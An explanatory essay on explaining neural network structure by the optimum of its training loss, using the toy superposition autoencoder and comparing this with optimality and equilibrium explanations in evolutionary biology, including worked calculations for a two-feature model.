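# Explaining trained networks by the optimum of their loss: solvable toy models and their limits

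## What it means to explain a network by its training objective

A loss-optimal analysis explains the structure of a trained neural network by working out which weights would minimise its training loss. If those weights have a distinctive structure and the trained network has it too, the researcher concludes that the network has this structure because it minimises the loss. Researchers most often use this argument to explain why networks represent more properties of their input than they have dimensions.

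### Weights, loss and critical points

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of the process: an architecture, which fixes how the weights turn an input into an output; a dataset; an objective, usually called the loss, which scores the outputs so that lower is better; and a learning rule. The standard learning rule is gradient descent. It starts from random weights θ, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient, ∇L) and takes a small step downhill, over and over:

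θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses only a random batch of the data, which makes the steps noisy. This version is called stochastic gradient descent.

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. The lowest point is the global minimum, which is what "optimum" means in a loss-optimal analysis. A local minimum is the bottom of a shallower valley. A saddle is like a mountain pass, level at that point but with a way down on either side. All of these, along with maxima, are critical points, meaning that the gradient there is zero. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it cannot distinguish a good critical point from a bad one. *Learning Without Training* (2026) mentions a network trained to compute the absolute value |t|, which two simple units can do exactly, that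 ends up with a constant output after a poor choice of starting weights.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The most common hypothesis is that every feature has a direction in that space, and that the point for an input is the sum of the directions of its active features, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

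A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction wrongly includes part of it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough to study this trade exactly. Their toy autoencoder receives a vector x of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so that it is active with probability p = 1 − S. A matrix W squeezes the n features into m dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

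h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The vector b holds one adjustable offset, or bias, for each feature, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises a weighted squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

With five features and two dimensions, the whole solution can be drawn as arrows from a common centre, one for each feature the model represents. Elhage and colleagues trained this model on features of varying importance. When the features were dense (almost always active), the two most important ones had perpendicular arrows and the other three had none. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs (arrows pointing in opposite directions), and the fifth still had no arrow. At 90%, all five had arrows,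 which formed a pentagon.

To see why, leave out the ReLU first. The loss of the resulting linear model then behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term shrinks as an arrow's length approaches 1, and this reduction is the benefit of representing a feature. The second term, interference, grows with every overlap between arrows. In the linear model, an extra feature always adds more interference than benefit, so the optimum represents the m most important features as perpendicular arrows and discards the rest. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trace this result to 1989.

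The ReLU reduces interference between features that share dimensions. Suppose that the five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each arrow has length 1, and only one feature is active, at full strength. Its own readout is 1. Its two neighbours, 72° away, read about 0.31, and the two features on the far side, 144° away, read about −0.81. The ReLU alone sets the negative readings to zero. A slightly negative bias can remove the 0.31 readings as well, although it also weakens faint but genuine signals. Interference becomes a problem when several features are active at once and their contributions add up, but this is rare when features are sparse. Whether sharing dimensions lowers the loss therefore depends on p and on the importances, and a phase diagram can show which kind of solution has the lowest loss at each setting.

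### Three accounts of the same pentagon

In a loss-optimal analysis, the researcher assumes a distribution for the features and writes the expected loss as a function of the weights. They then find the weights that minimise it, either by solving the equations or by comparing a few candidate solutions constructed by hand, and vary p, n, m and the importances to see how the minimiser changes. For the five features, the claim would be that the pentagon has a lower loss than two antipodal pairs at p = 0.1 and a higher one at p = 0.2. The researcher can establish this without examining a trained network, and can also use it to predict cases that nobody has trained yet, such as that a pentagon should replace the pairs as the features become rarer.

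Mechanistic interpretability starts instead from the trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for explaining a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. A researcher using these techniques would measure the angles between the columns of the trained W, follow an input through the readout, and alter a weight to test the explanation. This explains how the network recovers five features from two numbers, and the explanation is equally good if a better arrangement exists.

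A third kind of account follows the network through training. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way and looks for the answer in its training history. For instance, researchers found that image classifiers performed better when they prevented the formation of neurons that respond very strongly to a single class, such as cats, even though such neurons might seem necessary. Saphra had earlier compared structures of this kind to the human tailbone in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. Studying training can also reveal facts that the optimum does not contain. Simon and colleagues recount that deep networks without nonlinearities learn the components of a task one after another, strongest first, but the final weights need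 not show that there was an order.

The loss-optimal account and Saphra's both answer a "why" question, the first by the optimum that training approaches and the second by the course that training takes. Explanations of the first kind are common outside machine learning. In neuroscience, "normative" theories explain what sensory neurons respond to by an objective that those responses optimise (*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling*, 2024). For language models, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a "teleological" approach in *Embers of Autoregression*. They characterise the training task, the training data and the architecture, then ask what kind of system these would produce. They reasoned that a system shaped by next-word prediction should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. As they expected,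 GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

McCoy and colleagues only needed to know which way the training objective pushes a model. They never computed an optimum, and they did not expect every property of a language model to follow from its goal. A loss-optimal analysis is far more exact because it specifies the weights, so it has to assume more.

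### Five premises

To get from "these weights minimise the loss of a toy model" to "this is why the real network looks as it does", one needs all of the following:

1. The toy model keeps what matters about the real network.
2. The loss in the analysis is the loss that the network trained on.
3. The stated optimum really is the optimum.
4. Training reaches that optimum.
5. The structure depends on the optimum and not on accidents of training.

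If premise 1 is false, the derivation is still true of the toy model but implies nothing about the network. Elhage and colleagues generated their data assuming that features are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance. All three assumptions are plausible for language, but the team still found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later evidence is mixed. Researchers have since extracted millions of feature directions from language models, which fits a model with one direction per feature. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites cases where language models represent a quantity along a curve or a concept in several dimensions, and the toy autoencoder has no counterpart to either.

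If premise 2 fails, the analysis has found the minimum of the wrong loss. The toy autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next word and then usually trained further on instructions and human preferences. The premise can also fail less obviously, because the learning rule can add an unstated term to the loss. Simon and colleagues report a 2025 result by Cohen and others for training in which every step uses the full dataset. For several optimisers, the path of the weights closely follows a smooth descent on the loss plus a penalty on its curvature. Such training can favour a broad minimum over a narrow one whose loss is equal or even slightly lower, which an analysis of the loss alone would not predict.

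Establishing premise 3 takes more than checking the algebra, because many published "optima" are only the best of a short list of candidates. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of four candidate solutions. They left out a fifth, in which the three features form a triangle in the plane, although elsewhere in the same work they call an equilateral triangle the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. Such a comparison ranks only the listed candidates. If an unlisted solution has a lower loss, optimality cannot explain the network's structure, and even a perfect match between the trained weights and the favoured candidate would need some other cause.

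Premise 4 concerns attainment, or whether training reaches the optimum. If it is false, the optimum describes weights that the network does not have. Even toy models give reason for doubt. Elhage and colleagues found gradient descent so unreliable with two hidden dimensions that they fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to recall features after a delay, in which only about 8% to 54% of runs ended in the geometries that the analysis covers. In large networks, the weights may never settle. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, point to evidence that they often oscillate indefinitely under stochastic gradient descent. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the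 size of the gradient, which should fall towards zero as the weights approach a critical point. It fell for an image classifier on the small CIFAR-10 dataset and for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it hardly fell, and for a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet dataset it rose, while the loss kept improving in both cases. Attainment therefore cannot be taken for granted, though these results do not prove that the structure of these networks differs from the optimal one, since weights can keep changing while the angles between features stay much the same.

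Premise 5 can fail even when a network is exactly at an optimum. The loss of the toy autoencoder depends on W only through WᵀW, which encodes the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so rotating the whole pentagon by 20° doesn't change the loss. The optimum can therefore explain why the arrows form a pentagon, but which neuron responds to which mixture of features depends on where training started. The best-known case of the problem is neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Superposition produces them, but they also appear in models with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and others on such models, in which random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron and a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Explaining those neurons by a shortage of dimensions would be wrong, even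 if the mathematics were sound. So the premise needs a separate check for each structure being explained.

Premise 4 is harder to assess than the others because it can fail by degrees. A network may miss the optimum slightly or by a lot, and it may have a higher loss than the optimum while sharing most of its structure. Biologists face the same difficulty when they explain a trait as the best available. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a different kind of ideal solution can help explain a network that only approximates it. But a network that stopped at a poor local minimum also approximates the optimum in some sense, so it is unclear how much the optimum explains when training doesn't reach it.

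## Optimality and equilibrium explanations in evolutionary biology

Biologists explain many traits much as a loss-optimal analysis explains a network. They work out which form of a trait would serve the organism best, then compare it with the form they find in nature. Evolution does not necessarily reach the best form, so biologists have argued since the 1970s over how much these explanations are worth.

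### The parts of an optimality model

*Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (Parker and Maynard Smith, 1990) is the standard introduction to these models. A model specifies a strategy set, the range of forms the trait could take, and a currency, the quantity to maximise. Ideally the currency is fitness, roughly the expected number of descendants, but biologists often use something easier to measure, such as energy gained per hour. Constraints and trade-offs determine how much of the currency each strategy yields. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, points out that these parts only identify the best strategy. To explain why animals use it, the biologist needs further assumptions about why evolution would lead to that strategy.

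Rice uses G. A. Parker's 1978 model of dung flies as an example. A female mates with several males, and Parker found that the second male fertilises about 80% of the eggs. A male therefore guards the female after mating. Searching and guarding took 156 minutes on average, so a cycle lasts 156 + c minutes, where c is the time spent copulating. The strategy set is the possible values of c, and the currency is the rate at which a male fertilises eggs.

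Longer copulation fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If g(c) is the average share of eggs fertilised, the best c maximises

g(c) / (156 + c)

At the maximum, g′(c) = g(c)/(156 + c), so a male should leave when one more minute with this female would bring him no more than his average minute does. On Parker's measured curve, this happens at 41 minutes. The flies copulated for 36 minutes on average.

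The prediction is 14% above the observed time, but the shorter time probably reduces a male's fertilisation rate by much less. If g(c) follows a simple saturating curve, 1 − e^(−kc), with k chosen so that the optimum falls at 41 minutes, a male who stops at 36 minutes loses only about half a per cent of his fertilisation rate. The rate is nearly flat around its peak, so selection for the extra five minutes would be weak.

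Even a perfect match would explain the flies' behaviour only if Rice's further assumptions held. Males that fertilise eggs faster must have higher fitness, and their offspring must inherit the behaviour. Selection must also outweigh drift, the random change in how common a gene is. Modellers usually remove drift by assuming an infinite population.

### Fisher's argument for equal numbers

Parker's calculation treats a male's best choice as independent of what other males do. When it does depend on them, the best strategy for an individual can differ from the state in which the population settles. The standard example is the sex ratio. The philosopher Elliott Sober recounts that Darwin suggested an explanation of it in *The Descent of Man* and withdrew it in the second edition. Carl Düsing published a mathematical model in 1884, and the geneticist R. A. Fisher gave the best-known version of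 the argument in 1930.

Every child has one father and one mother. If 100 males and 300 females have 600 children between them, the males average six each and the females two. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, sets out what follows in six steps:

1. Suppose that fewer males than females are born.
2. A newborn male can then expect more offspring than a newborn female.
3. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons therefore have more grandchildren than average.
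4. The genes behind that tendency spread, and male births become more common.
5. The advantage shrinks as the ratio approaches 1:1.
6. The same argument applies with the sexes exchanged, so 1:1 is the equilibrium.

Strictly, selection equalises the total effort that parents spend on each sex. If a son costs C₁ and a daughter C₂, the equilibrium share of sons is

r = C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

so a species in which sons cost twice as much as daughters should produce one son for every two daughters.

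At this equilibrium, a parent gains nothing by producing the equilibrium mix of sons and daughters. Both yield the same number of grandchildren for the same parental investment, so a parent who has only sons does as well as one who has both. Hamilton simulated a population in which one type of mother produced only sons, another only daughters, and a third equal numbers. After he disturbed the population, its sex ratio returned to 1:1, although two of the three types still produced only one sex.

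A 1:1 sex ratio is not best for the population either, since the population could grow faster with fewer males if each could fertilise many females. But an extra male in such a population would leave so many offspring that the genes for producing males would spread.

### Hamilton's wasps

Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered small insects that break this assumption. In his model, N females, called foundresses, lay equal numbers of eggs on one host, such as a fly pupa. Their offspring mate with each other there, and only the mated daughters leave to find new hosts. A mother's sons compete largely with their own brothers, so extra sons benefit her less.

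Hamilton counts a female's fitness as her daughters plus the matings her sons obtain. Suppose that a share r of her offspring are sons, while the other N − 1 foundresses use the share r₀. Relative to the size of her brood, her fitness is

F = 1 − 2r + N·r / (r + (N − 1)r₀)

The population is at equilibrium when a female cannot do better than the others by changing her own r. Setting the slope of F to zero at r = r₀ gives

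r = (N − 1) / 2N

The formula gives 25% sons for two foundresses, 45% for ten, and approaches Fisher's 50% as the number grows. It gives zero for a lone foundress, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Hamilton's most extreme example is the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, whose males usually mate inside their mother and die before they are born.

With two foundresses, the formula for F gives these values for a female's fitness:

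| Her share of sons | Partner has almost no sons | Partner has 25% sons | Partner has 50% sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

Two females who each had almost no sons would score 4 between them, the highest total in the table. But either could raise her own score from 2 to 2.5 by switching to 25% sons, so this arrangement would not last. When both use 25%, neither can gain by changing, though their total is only 3. A female with 50% sons outscores a partner with 25%, by 1.33 to 1.17, but her type still declines because 25% scores higher than 50% in each column. Hamilton called 25% "unbeatable" and avoided "optimum" because 25% is not the best reply to every other strategy. Biologists now call such a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that no alternative can spread once nearly the whole population uses it.

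Hamilton found that the answer depends on genetics, which the formula ignores. In many of these insects, males develop from unfertilised eggs and inherit only from their mother. When he simulated this form of inheritance for two foundresses, the stable share was between 20.5% and 21.5%, and he could not explain why it differed from the formula. *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (Taylor and Bulmer, 1980) later derived separate equilibria for this form of inheritance and the ordinary one.

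The result changes far more if genes in the father control the sex ratio. For two foundresses, control by his X chromosome gives about 7% sons and control by his Y chromosome gives 50%. If mating is random across the population, a Y chromosome whose sperm always outcompetes X-bearing sperm spreads until no females remain. Starting with one such male in 1,000 and two offspring per female, Hamilton expected less than one female in the whole population by the fifteenth generation.

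Evidence from wasps supported the direction of Hamilton's prediction but not its size. *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae. In experiments that Hamilton cites, H. G. Wylie found 20% sons under control conditions and 59% when a female encountered both earlier eggs and other wasps on the host, whereas Hamilton's prediction never exceeds 50% for any value of N.

### Do such explanations cite causes?

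Fisher's argument explains a 1:1 sex ratio without describing the species' earlier sex ratios. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, considered this the point of the argument. An ordinary causal explanation traces how an outcome came about, whereas an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have come about "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired". A population that starts with 10% males and one that starts with 90% both end at 1:1, as long as parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce and pass the difference on.

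The philosopher Michael Strevens regards even this as a causal explanation. In his example, a ball released anywhere on the rim of a basin ends at the bottom. The explanation still cites the ball's starting point and path, but only as members of a large class. Rice replies that, on this view, adding the exact path should improve the explanation, but that detail would hide what all the paths have in common. He also argues that the assumptions of an optimality model, such as an infinite population and an unchanging environment, misdescribe the causes so badly that the model cannot explain by describing them. For Rice, the explanation lies in how the equilibrium depends on trade-offs, such as the one between time spent copulating and time spent searching, and a trade-off is not an event that causes anything.

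Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, holds that optimality models cite selection as a cause and leave out other causes on purpose. Including the genes would wrongly suggest that the outcome was sensitive to them. But an explanation may leave out a cause only if mentioning it would barely change the probability of the trait. If selection favours one trait but the population has another because the favoured one never arose, selection alone doesn't explain the trait the population has.

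A biologist therefore has to look outside the model to learn whether it explains anything. Potochnik's *Explanatory Independence and Epistemic Interdependence* illustrates this with a model of when a virus should burst the bacterium it has infected. Bursting early starts the next generation sooner, but waiting allows more virus particles to build up. The model contains no genes, but Bull and colleagues checked it against genetic evidence. They found that the genes controlling the timing had few other effects, so selection could adjust the timing without disturbing the rest of the virus.

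The sex ratio partly supports both sides. Rice's account fits the fact that 1:1 is common among species with very different mechanisms of sex determination, which the genetic history of any one species could not explain. The formula r = C₂/(C₁ + C₂) also shows what would change the ratio. But the runaway Y chromosome is a problem for any account that relies on trade-offs alone, because sons and daughters can take the same resources to produce as before, yet the population ends up all male. Fisher's result also requires that the genes controlling the ratio spread in proportion to the number of grandchildren. Rice can include this among his further assumptions, which he agrees must be accurate, but then, as Potochnik argues, the explanation depends on facts about inheritance that it doesn't describe. Steps 2 to 4 of Fisher's argument are also hard to read as anything but a causal process, even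 if they leave out most of the detail.

### Spandrels and the charge of storytelling

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the best-known attack on optimality explanations. It criticized evolutionary biologists for dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. The title refers to the tapering spaces between the arches that support the domes of St Mark's in Venice (strictly pendentives, as Steadman notes in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*). A dome on round arches leaves these spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, though the mosaics fill them so well that they might seem to exist for the mosaics. A trait can likewise be a by-product of something else in the organism, in which case it is a mistake to ask what the trait is best for.

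Gould and Lewontin also argued that an organism's development and ancestry restrict which forms can evolve. Potochnik describes a later example from Gould, the West Indian land snail *Cerion*. A shell of a given size has fewer whorls if the whorls are larger, and all *Cerion* shells grow in the same three phases. The number of whorls, the size and the overall shape therefore change together, so a model that optimised each separately would fail.

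*The Spandrels of San Marco* also criticised how biologists handled failed explanations. According to the paper, adaptationists recognised only one limit on perfection, the trade-offs between competing demands, so they counted even an imperfect trait as a product of adaptation. If one explanation failed, a biologist could propose another trade-off and keep the assumption of optimality. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper did not dispute natural selection, only the belief that it explains everything about the form of organisms.

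Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, replied that the charge of untestability applies equally to explanations based on by-products and constraints, which are just as easy to invent. They proposed separating three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection alone is enough to explain it and the trait is the best one locally available. The word "locally" excludes unrealistic alternatives, such as elephants escaping predators by flying. Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third.

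To test the strongest claim, Orzack and Sober take a model in which selection is the only force and check statistically whether its numerical prediction fits the data. A model that predicts only the direction correctly does not pass this test, so Wylie's wasps would support only the claim that selection was important. Judging the fit by eye is not enough either. One pair of biologists saw "incredible precision" in the same sex-ratio data in which another biologist saw "a great deal of scatter". Even a formal test can mislead. For example, Hamilton's formula predicts no sons for a lone foundress, so a single son makes the usual goodness-of-fit statistic infinite.

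Orzack and Sober also require individuals, not just the population average, to fit the prediction. The average is not enough because a population can have a sex ratio of exactly 1:1 while many of its mothers produce only one sex, as in Hamilton's simulation. Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies in evolutionary biology that had collected the necessary data. One concerned a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter another female's. In a New Hampshire population, the mix of the two behaviours did not differ significantly from the prediction, and the females did not differ significantly from each other, so they accepted the behaviour as optimal.

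### When the best state cannot last

Sometimes selection is strong and the best trait already exists, but it still cannot spread to the whole population. The sickle-cell gene is the standard example. In regions with malaria, carriers, who have one sickle copy and one normal copy, are better protected against the disease than people with two normal copies, but people with two sickle copies have a serious disease of their own.

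A population consisting entirely of carriers would have the highest fitness, but it would last one generation. Carriers do not breed true: on average a quarter of their children have two normal copies, half are carriers and a quarter have two sickle copies. If having two normal copies lowers fitness by a fraction s relative to carriers, and having two sickle copies lowers it by t, then under random mating the sickle gene settles at a share of

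q = s / (s + t)

of all copies. For illustration, take s = 0.1 and t = 1. The sickle gene then makes up about 9% of copies, only about 17% of people are carriers, and average fitness stays about 9% below that of a carrier. In Orzack and Sober's terms, selection is an important cause here, but the best trait cannot take over.

The same equilibrium also maximises average fitness, which is 1 − s(1 − q)² − tq², so the population reaches the best mix of genotypes that random mating allows. Whether that mix counts as optimal depends on whether the biologist treats inheritance as one of the constraints or as something that prevented selection from reaching the optimum.

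### From organisms to networks

Each part of an optimality model has a rough counterpart in a loss-optimal analysis:

| Evolution | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Currency | Training loss, which training lowers |
| Strategy set | All the weights that the architecture allows |
| Constraints and trade-offs | Number of dimensions; frequency and importance of the features |
| Inheritance, mutation and drift | Optimiser, step size and noise from random batches |
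| State in which the population settles | Weights at the end of training |

Inheritance corresponds to the optimiser because both determine how one state turns into the next. Gradient descent also has a counterpart to the sickle-cell problem. With a fixed learning rate η, it cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature is greater than 2/η, even if that minimum has the lowest loss, because each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

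The comparison with evolution fails for the currency, the quantity being optimised, because Parker had to infer what male dung flies maximise. His five-minute error could come from the wrong currency, an inaccurate curve, a missing constraint or incomplete evolution, and comparing 41 with 36 cannot show which. The designer of a toy network writes down the loss and the data, and can calculate exactly how far the trained weights fall short of the proposed optimum. This removes most of the freedom that Gould and Lewontin objected to, since a researcher cannot choose a new loss after a failed prediction. Researchers regain much of that freedom with real language models, because nobody has written down the models' features or how important each one is.

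Training also usually involves one network, whereas selection acts on a population of competing variants. In the toy autoencoder, the loss at given weights doesn't depend on other networks, so nothing corresponds to Hamilton's gap between the best arrangement for two foundresses and the stable one. If the network ends above the minimum, the cause is where it started, how its weights changed or when training stopped. A single network also has no ancestors, so a leftover of the kind Saphra compared to the tailbone would have to come from earlier in its own training.

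Biologists have another reason for confidence in optimality explanations, but it doesn't carry over to trained networks. Potochnik cites work by Eshel and Feldman showing that long-term evolution under constant selection approaches an optimum or an evolutionarily stable strategy whatever the genetic system, given enough time for many mutations to appear. Gradient descent from one starting point may never make the change that would take it to a lower minimum. Researchers can train many copies and keep the one with the lowest loss, as Elhage and colleagues did, but the copies don't compete or reproduce as organisms do.

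Training many copies of a network makes it possible to apply Orzack and Sober's test, with each run treated as an individual. Suppose an analysis predicts that a network will represent five of its eight features. If half the runs represent four and the other half six, the average matches the prediction but no single run does.

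## When it pays to store two features in one dimension

The smallest toy autoencoder with fewer dimensions than features has two features and one dimension. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of three candidate solutions for this model and compared them with trained networks. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath solved the model exactly and found a solution that was not among the three candidates.

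### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

To find out why extra features can pay once the model has a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues sorted the inputs by how many features are active. Let Lₖ be the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, added up over every choice of those k. The expected loss is then

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

When no feature is active, only a positive bias can cause an error, so L₀ is just a penalty on positive biases. When one feature is active at full strength, the loss looks much like the linear one:

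L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

As before, the first sum is the benefit and the second is the interference. In the linear model, an overlap of −0.5 adds as much to the loss as an overlap of 0.5, because the loss squares both. Here the ReLU turns a negative readout into zero, which is the correct value for an inactive feature, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

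An m-dimensional space has room for at most 2m directions if every two of them must be at least 90° apart. A network reaches that limit by storing two features in opposite directions along each of m perpendicular axes. With more than 2m features, some pairs must overlap positively, and the network needs negative biases to suppress the resulting interference.

L₁ matters most when inputs rarely have two active features. With five features and p = 0.1, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one and 8% have two or more. With 400 features and p = 0.01, about nine inputs in ten have at least two active features. Elhage and colleagues argue that L₁ is still informative for such networks, because trained networks tend to arrange features in small groups, and a feature interferes only with others in its group. When p = 0.01, the two features in a group of two are both active on one input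 in 10,000.

### The two-feature calculation

With n = 2 and m = 1, the matrix W consists of two numbers, w₁ and w₂. Let the features have importances 1 and I, and leave out the biases. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3. The three candidates are:

- W = [1, 0], which ignores feature 2
- W = [0, 1], which ignores feature 1
- W = [1, −1], the antipodal solution, which stores both

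If the network ignores feature 2, it reproduces feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The error is the whole value of feature 2, which is active with probability p, so the expected loss is Ip/3. By the same reasoning, ignoring feature 1 gives an expected loss of p/3.

The antipodal network stores the difference h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it exactly. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For example, if x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, then h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.4. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

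| Active features | Probability | Loss when ignoring feature 2 | Loss of the antipodal solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | I/3 | 0 |
| Both | p² | I/3 | (1 + I)/6 |

For I up to 1, ignoring feature 2 costs no more than ignoring feature 1. The antipodal solution therefore has the lowest loss of the three when p²(1 + I)/6 is less than Ip/3, or

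p < 2I / (1 + I)

For I = 0.25, the boundary is at p = 0.4. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0083 if the model ignores feature 2 and only 0.0021 with the antipodal solution. At p = 0.8, ignoring feature 2 is better, with a loss of 0.067 compared to 0.133. If both features are equally important, the antipodal solution has the lower loss at every p below 1. Above I = 1, feature 1 becomes the less important feature and so the one to ignore, and the boundary becomes 2/(1 + I).

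This result depends on the features being independent. If the two are never active together, the antipodal solution has zero loss. If they are always active together, its loss is p(1 + I)/6, which is at least Ip/3 for I up to 1. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on such data followed the same pattern. They placed mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, and co-occurring features in perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions.

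The boundary also depends on how the feature values are distributed. Shi and colleagues analyze the same model with features that are either 0 or 1. When both features are active, they cancel completely and the network loses both, so the antipodal solution has a loss of 2p², compared with p for ignoring one of two equally important features. This lowers the boundary from p = 1 to p = 1/2. Shi and colleagues also show that the best linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so the antipodal solution depends on the ReLU.

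Making both features rarer always favours storing both if the loss has no penalty on the weights, but not if it has one. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the calculation with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, similar to the weight decay common in practice. The penalty adds λ to the loss of a network that stores one feature and 2λ to that of the antipodal solution. With I = 0.25 and λ = 0.003, the antipodal solution beats ignoring feature 2 only for p between 0.04 and 0.36. Below that range, feature 2 is so rare that storing it reduces the error by less than the extra λ.

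### Why the switch looks abrupt

With I = 0.25, the lowest of the three losses is the antipodal loss up to p = 0.4 and the loss from ignoring feature 2 after that. The two are equal at the boundary, so the lowest loss doesn't jump, but its slope drops from 0.167 to 0.083. The slope halves at the boundary for any I below 1. Physicists call a transition with a jump in the slope first-order. The best weights also jump, with w₂ going directly from −1 to 0. Guo and colleagues found that in networks with thousands of features, the number of represented features instead rises continuously with the number of dimensions.

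But comparing three fixed candidates was almost bound to show a jump, because the comparison includes no intermediate weights. To find out whether the true minimum jumps, we have to calculate the loss for every w₁ and w₂.

### The missing fourth solution

McGrath did this calculation for the model without biases. Many of the minima he found resembled one of the three candidates. But when both features were common and important, he also found a minimum near w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, which he called the "confused feature" regime.

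With these weights, both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2. The network records how much is active in total and cannot tell which feature is responsible. Each output is wrong by half the difference between the features, so for I = 1 the expected loss is

p/3 − p²/4

This loss is always less than the p/3 from ignoring one feature, and it is less than the antipodal solution's p²/3 when p exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.8, the fourth solution has a loss of 0.107 and the antipodal one 0.213. At equal importance, the antipodal solution has the lowest loss of the original three candidates at every p below 1, so comparing only those three gives the wrong answer for more than two fifths of the possible values of p.

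Unequal features have the same problem. At I = 0.25 and p = 0.8, ignoring feature 2 was the best candidate, with a loss of 0.067, but the weights W = [0.9, 0.35] have a lower loss, about 0.053. Without a bias, a network that ignores feature 2 always outputs zero for it, although the feature is active 80% of the time. With a small positive w₂, the network outputs a positive value for feature 2 whenever feature 1 is active.

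With a bias, the network can ignore feature 2 and output its average value, p/2, which lowers the loss from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). At I = 1 this equals the loss of McGrath's fourth solution, so the fourth solution no longer has an advantage over ignoring a feature. At I = 0.25 and p = 0.8, the loss falls to 0.027, half that of W = [0.9, 0.35]. The confused-feature regime is therefore due in large part to the missing biases, but the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had biases. The fourth solution has an advantage when features occur together. If two equally important features are always active together, its loss is p/12, while ignoring one of them gives a loss of p/3, or p/12 with the best readout of the other.

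The toy autoencoder cannot produce that best readout because it can apply only a bias and a ReLU. With those, ignoring a feature gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which exceeds p/12 for every p below 1. Elhage and colleagues saw such merging in networks with three pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions. At p below about 0.05 the six features formed a hexagon, and as p rose, one pair after another collapsed into a shared direction.

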